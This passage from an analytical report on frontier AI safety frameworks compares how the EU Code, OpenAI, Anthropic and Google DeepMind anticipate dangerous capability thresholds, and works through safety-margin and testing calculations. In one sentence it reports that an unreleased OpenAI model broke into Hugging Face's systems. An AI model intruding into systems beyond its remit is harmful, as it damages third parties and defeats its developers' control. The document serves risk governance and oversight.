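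During training, companies run quick tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of computation or a stage of development. They must carry out the full assessment at least once before the model goes on the market. That assessment includes the probability and severity of harm, but a rating such as "moderate" is enough, so a company can comply without calculating a fault tree. The Code also calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts disagree about what counts as state of the art.

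### The companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework it wrote for the Code, gives no dates for reaching higher tiers. The full version, which the Code requires OpenAI to share with EU officials, may include them. METR's sample framework, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), lists estimates of such dates among its contents.

Most of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with models that testers can already run. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower limit on a model's ability, because better tools and prompts may draw out more later. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. For models at the Critical level, the framework applies earlier and requires safeguards during development. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier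 AI risk* set out separate protections for research, use by staff and public release.

Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the previous version, the company had to decide whether each model needed a fixed set of protections. The new version keeps the capability thresholds but puts more weight on regular reports about the overall risk from all its models. Anthropic has to explain how a significantly more capable model changes the latest report only when it releases the model, well after training.

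Anthropic starts testing a model before the final version is ready. It runs automated tests on several snapshots of the model, reports the highest score of any snapshot for chemical and biological risks, and considers the trend during training as well as the final result. Slow tests still involve some forecasting. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its biological uplift trials and expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) on an earlier snapshot, then used automated scores to check that the final model had similar abilities.

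Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests with an alert level set below the formal threshold. This safety margin gives the company time to respond before a model reaches the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The tests require an existing model, but an alert can start preparations for the next one.

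Outsiders can't tell whether such a margin is large enough unless the company says how much risk it accepts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, and none reached 25% on defining a tolerable level of risk. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition for them. The review predates the 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it scored written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

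### OpenAI's planning assumption

OpenAI has also prepared for a threshold without forecasting when a model would reach it. On 10 December 2025, its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises with a hidden target to find, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach its High level. A model at that level can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

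A forecast from the two scores would have been of little use. The odds of success rose by a factor of 8.6 in three months, and another such rise would bring the score to 96%. Models would then have nearly solved the test, but their score would not show whether they could break into a well-defended company. The two models also differed in more than general ability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that OpenAI attributed much of the danger to models working on their own for longer.

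OpenAI replaced the point forecast with a bounding assumption, a deliberately high value that the planner uses instead of a best guess. In a fault tree, the planner runs the calculation with θ at the High level, regardless of how likely the next model is to reach it. The planner only has to believe that the level is within reach and no longer needs a date, which OpenAI did not give.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a false alarm compared with the cost of being late. Let q be the chance that the next model reaches the level, C the cost of preparing early, and L the extra loss if the model reaches the level before the safeguards are ready. Preparing early is cheaper on average if

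q × L > C

If the loss from preparing too late would be ten times the expense of preparing early, the developer should prepare whenever q, the probability that the next model will require the preparation, is above 10%. The decision is therefore the same whether q is 20% or 70%, even if forecasters can't tell which.

False alarms are also less wasteful when abilities keep rising. If the next model falls short of High but the one after it gets there, the company has built its safeguards a few months early, and much of the work is still useful. Running the safeguards can be expensive, though. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, because security workers need many of the same abilities as attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that it could not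 guarantee to prevent all cyber misuse without severely limiting defensive work.

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach the High level for biological weapons, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. The rating is limited evidence that the warning was right, because OpenAI sometimes rates a model High when it can't rule out that the model has reached that level. The same caution could have produced both the warning and the rating.

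In cybersecurity, the bound was too low. On 1 September 2026, less than nine months after the December statement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, one level above High. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had already reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned run, and was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Planning for High was reasonable in December, but assuming an upper bound protects a developer only if the model stays within it. The developer also needs to estimate how likely the next level is and how long its safeguards would take to build.

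### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's main response to Claude Mythos Preview came after it had measured the model's abilities. Early signs during training suggested very strong general abilities. For the first time, Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review, checking for behaviour that could damage its own systems before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, and tests then showed that it was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that only selected partners would get access, for defensive work. The restriction was voluntary, as the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it.

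Waiting for the measurements avoided a false alarm. Anthropic could restrict access without first building a new safeguard, so a late response could still work against misuse by the public. But it could not address the risk of theft during the six weeks when staff were already using the model. If a thief had copied the model in March, the April decision would have made no difference, so a developer needs a forecast to decide how much security against theft it needs.

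Anthropic also admitted finding oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model. A company that relies on measurement therefore still needs a safety margin.

### Cliff edges in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers call the effect of such a threshold a cliff-edge effect: a small change in a condition moves a plant abruptly from a safe state to a dangerous one. Floodwater just below the doorway of a generator room does no harm, but slightly higher water can disable every generator in the room. Analysts look for cliff edges by assuming a higher flood, a stronger earthquake or a longer power cut than the plant was designed for. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design standards require an adequate margin to avoid cliff edges.

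AI forecasters can search in the same way by running the fault tree at values of θ above the forecast and looking for a sudden rise in the probability of harm. In the earlier three-step example, the rise is gradual because each step has a steepness of 2. With a steepness of 20, the probability would rise from 12% at θ = 1.9 to 88% at θ = 2.1. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, θ would increase that much in a little over four months. A developer whose forecast range includes these values should prepare for the higher probability, even if its central forecast for θ is well below 1.9.

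Forecasters also need a margin, but it is harder to measure. An engineer can measure a doorway with a tape measure, while a forecaster has to use results from models that mostly fail to estimate the midpoint of the curve, where success rises steeply with ability. Both the location of that steep rise and the distance to it are therefore uncertain. The search also finds steep rises only on the routes to harm that someone has included in the tree.

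An AI developer's margin needs an expiry date because rising capability uses it up at about 0.55 units a year, whereas a reactor's margin against floods may last for decades. The cliff can also move closer if attackers build better tools around the same model, or further away if companies strengthen their defences.

### How large the margin should be

Suppose a developer will accept a probability of at most 1% for the harm in the three-step example. The tree gives 1% at θ = 0.89, so that is the limit. The best current model is at θ = 0, and the forecast for the next one is 0.55, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. At the central forecast, the probability of harm is only 0.2%, a fifth of what the developer accepts. Yet there is a 25% chance that the model will be above the limit. (If the limit marked the next capability tier, this 25% would be the kind of estimate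 the EU Code requires.)

If the developer wants to be 95% sure of staying below the limit, the condition is

forecast θ + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0.89

The second term is the safety margin, here 0.82 units. The forecast plus the margin is 1.37, so the plan fails. With this much uncertainty, the developer could accept a forecast of at most 0.07, hardly above the current model's level.

Another rule applies the 1% limit to the average probability of harm, the figure the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission prefers for such comparisons. The margin is then 0.43 units, which allows a forecast of up to 0.46. The plan still fails, because its average is 1.3%. The 95% rule is stricter here, but unlike the average, it doesn't account for how bad the remaining 5% of cases might be.

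The developer could instead strengthen its safeguards. At θ = 1.37, the tree gives a probability of about 6.5%. A safeguard that stops 85% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed lowers this to 1%, and the plan then meets the 95% rule. The 85% figure accounts for the uncertainty in θ and gives engineers a requirement they can test, provided the safeguard works as well against a stronger model as it does against the current one.

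### Replacing part of the margin with tests

The margin is so wide because it has to cover the whole training run. A developer that tests along the way only has to cover the stretch until the next test. Suppose the run continues the reinforcement learning of a model that is now at θ = 0, and each test measures θ with a standard error of 0.1. Suppose too that the expected gain and its uncertainty are spread evenly over the run, with independent errors in each stretch. With n evenly spaced tests,

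margin = 1.645 × √(0.1² + 0.5²/n)

The developer continues if the measured θ, the expected gain before the next test and the margin add up to no more than 0.89.

| Tests in the run | Expected gain between tests | Margin | Highest measured θ at which to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

If training goes exactly as forecast, the developer with four tests has to stop after the third, when the model is at 0.41. With ten tests it can finish, because the model is at about 0.50 when the last stretch of training begins. Adding more tests brings diminishing benefits, because the margin can't fall below 0.16 unless the measurement error also falls.

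Each decision to continue can carry up to a 5% chance of passing the limit before the next test. Ten decisions at the full 5% would give about a 40% chance of passing it at some point. The real chance would be lower, because most of the decisions come when the model is far from the limit. With frequent tests, the model would also usually pass the limit by only a little before the developer noticed. A developer that wants 95% confidence over the whole run still needs a larger margin than the table gives.

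For pretraining, the developer can schedule tests by the amount of computation used, as the Code allows. At the rates Ho and colleagues found for the LLaMA families, each doubling of computation adds about 0.08 to 0.14 units, so testing at every doubling would keep the expected gain between tests to about a tenth of a unit.

Measuring θ does not show where the limit is. If the position of the limit also has a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin with ten tests grows from 0.31 to 0.58, and more tests of general ability cannot bring it below 0.52. To reduce it further, testers have to test the steps of the attack directly at each stage and record partial successes. Such records showed exploit-writing ability rising before full exploits became common. An ability that appears abruptly between two tests would violate the assumptions behind the table, so a developer that suspects one should treat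 it as a separate case.

Tests during training also can't protect a model that someone steals before the next test. Before each stretch of training between tests, the developer needs security strong enough for the most capable model that stretch could plausibly produce. The Code fits this approach because it allows companies to add security in stages as capability rises. The forecast then has to be right only about the next stretch, but the company must be willing to stop training if the next level of security isn't ready.
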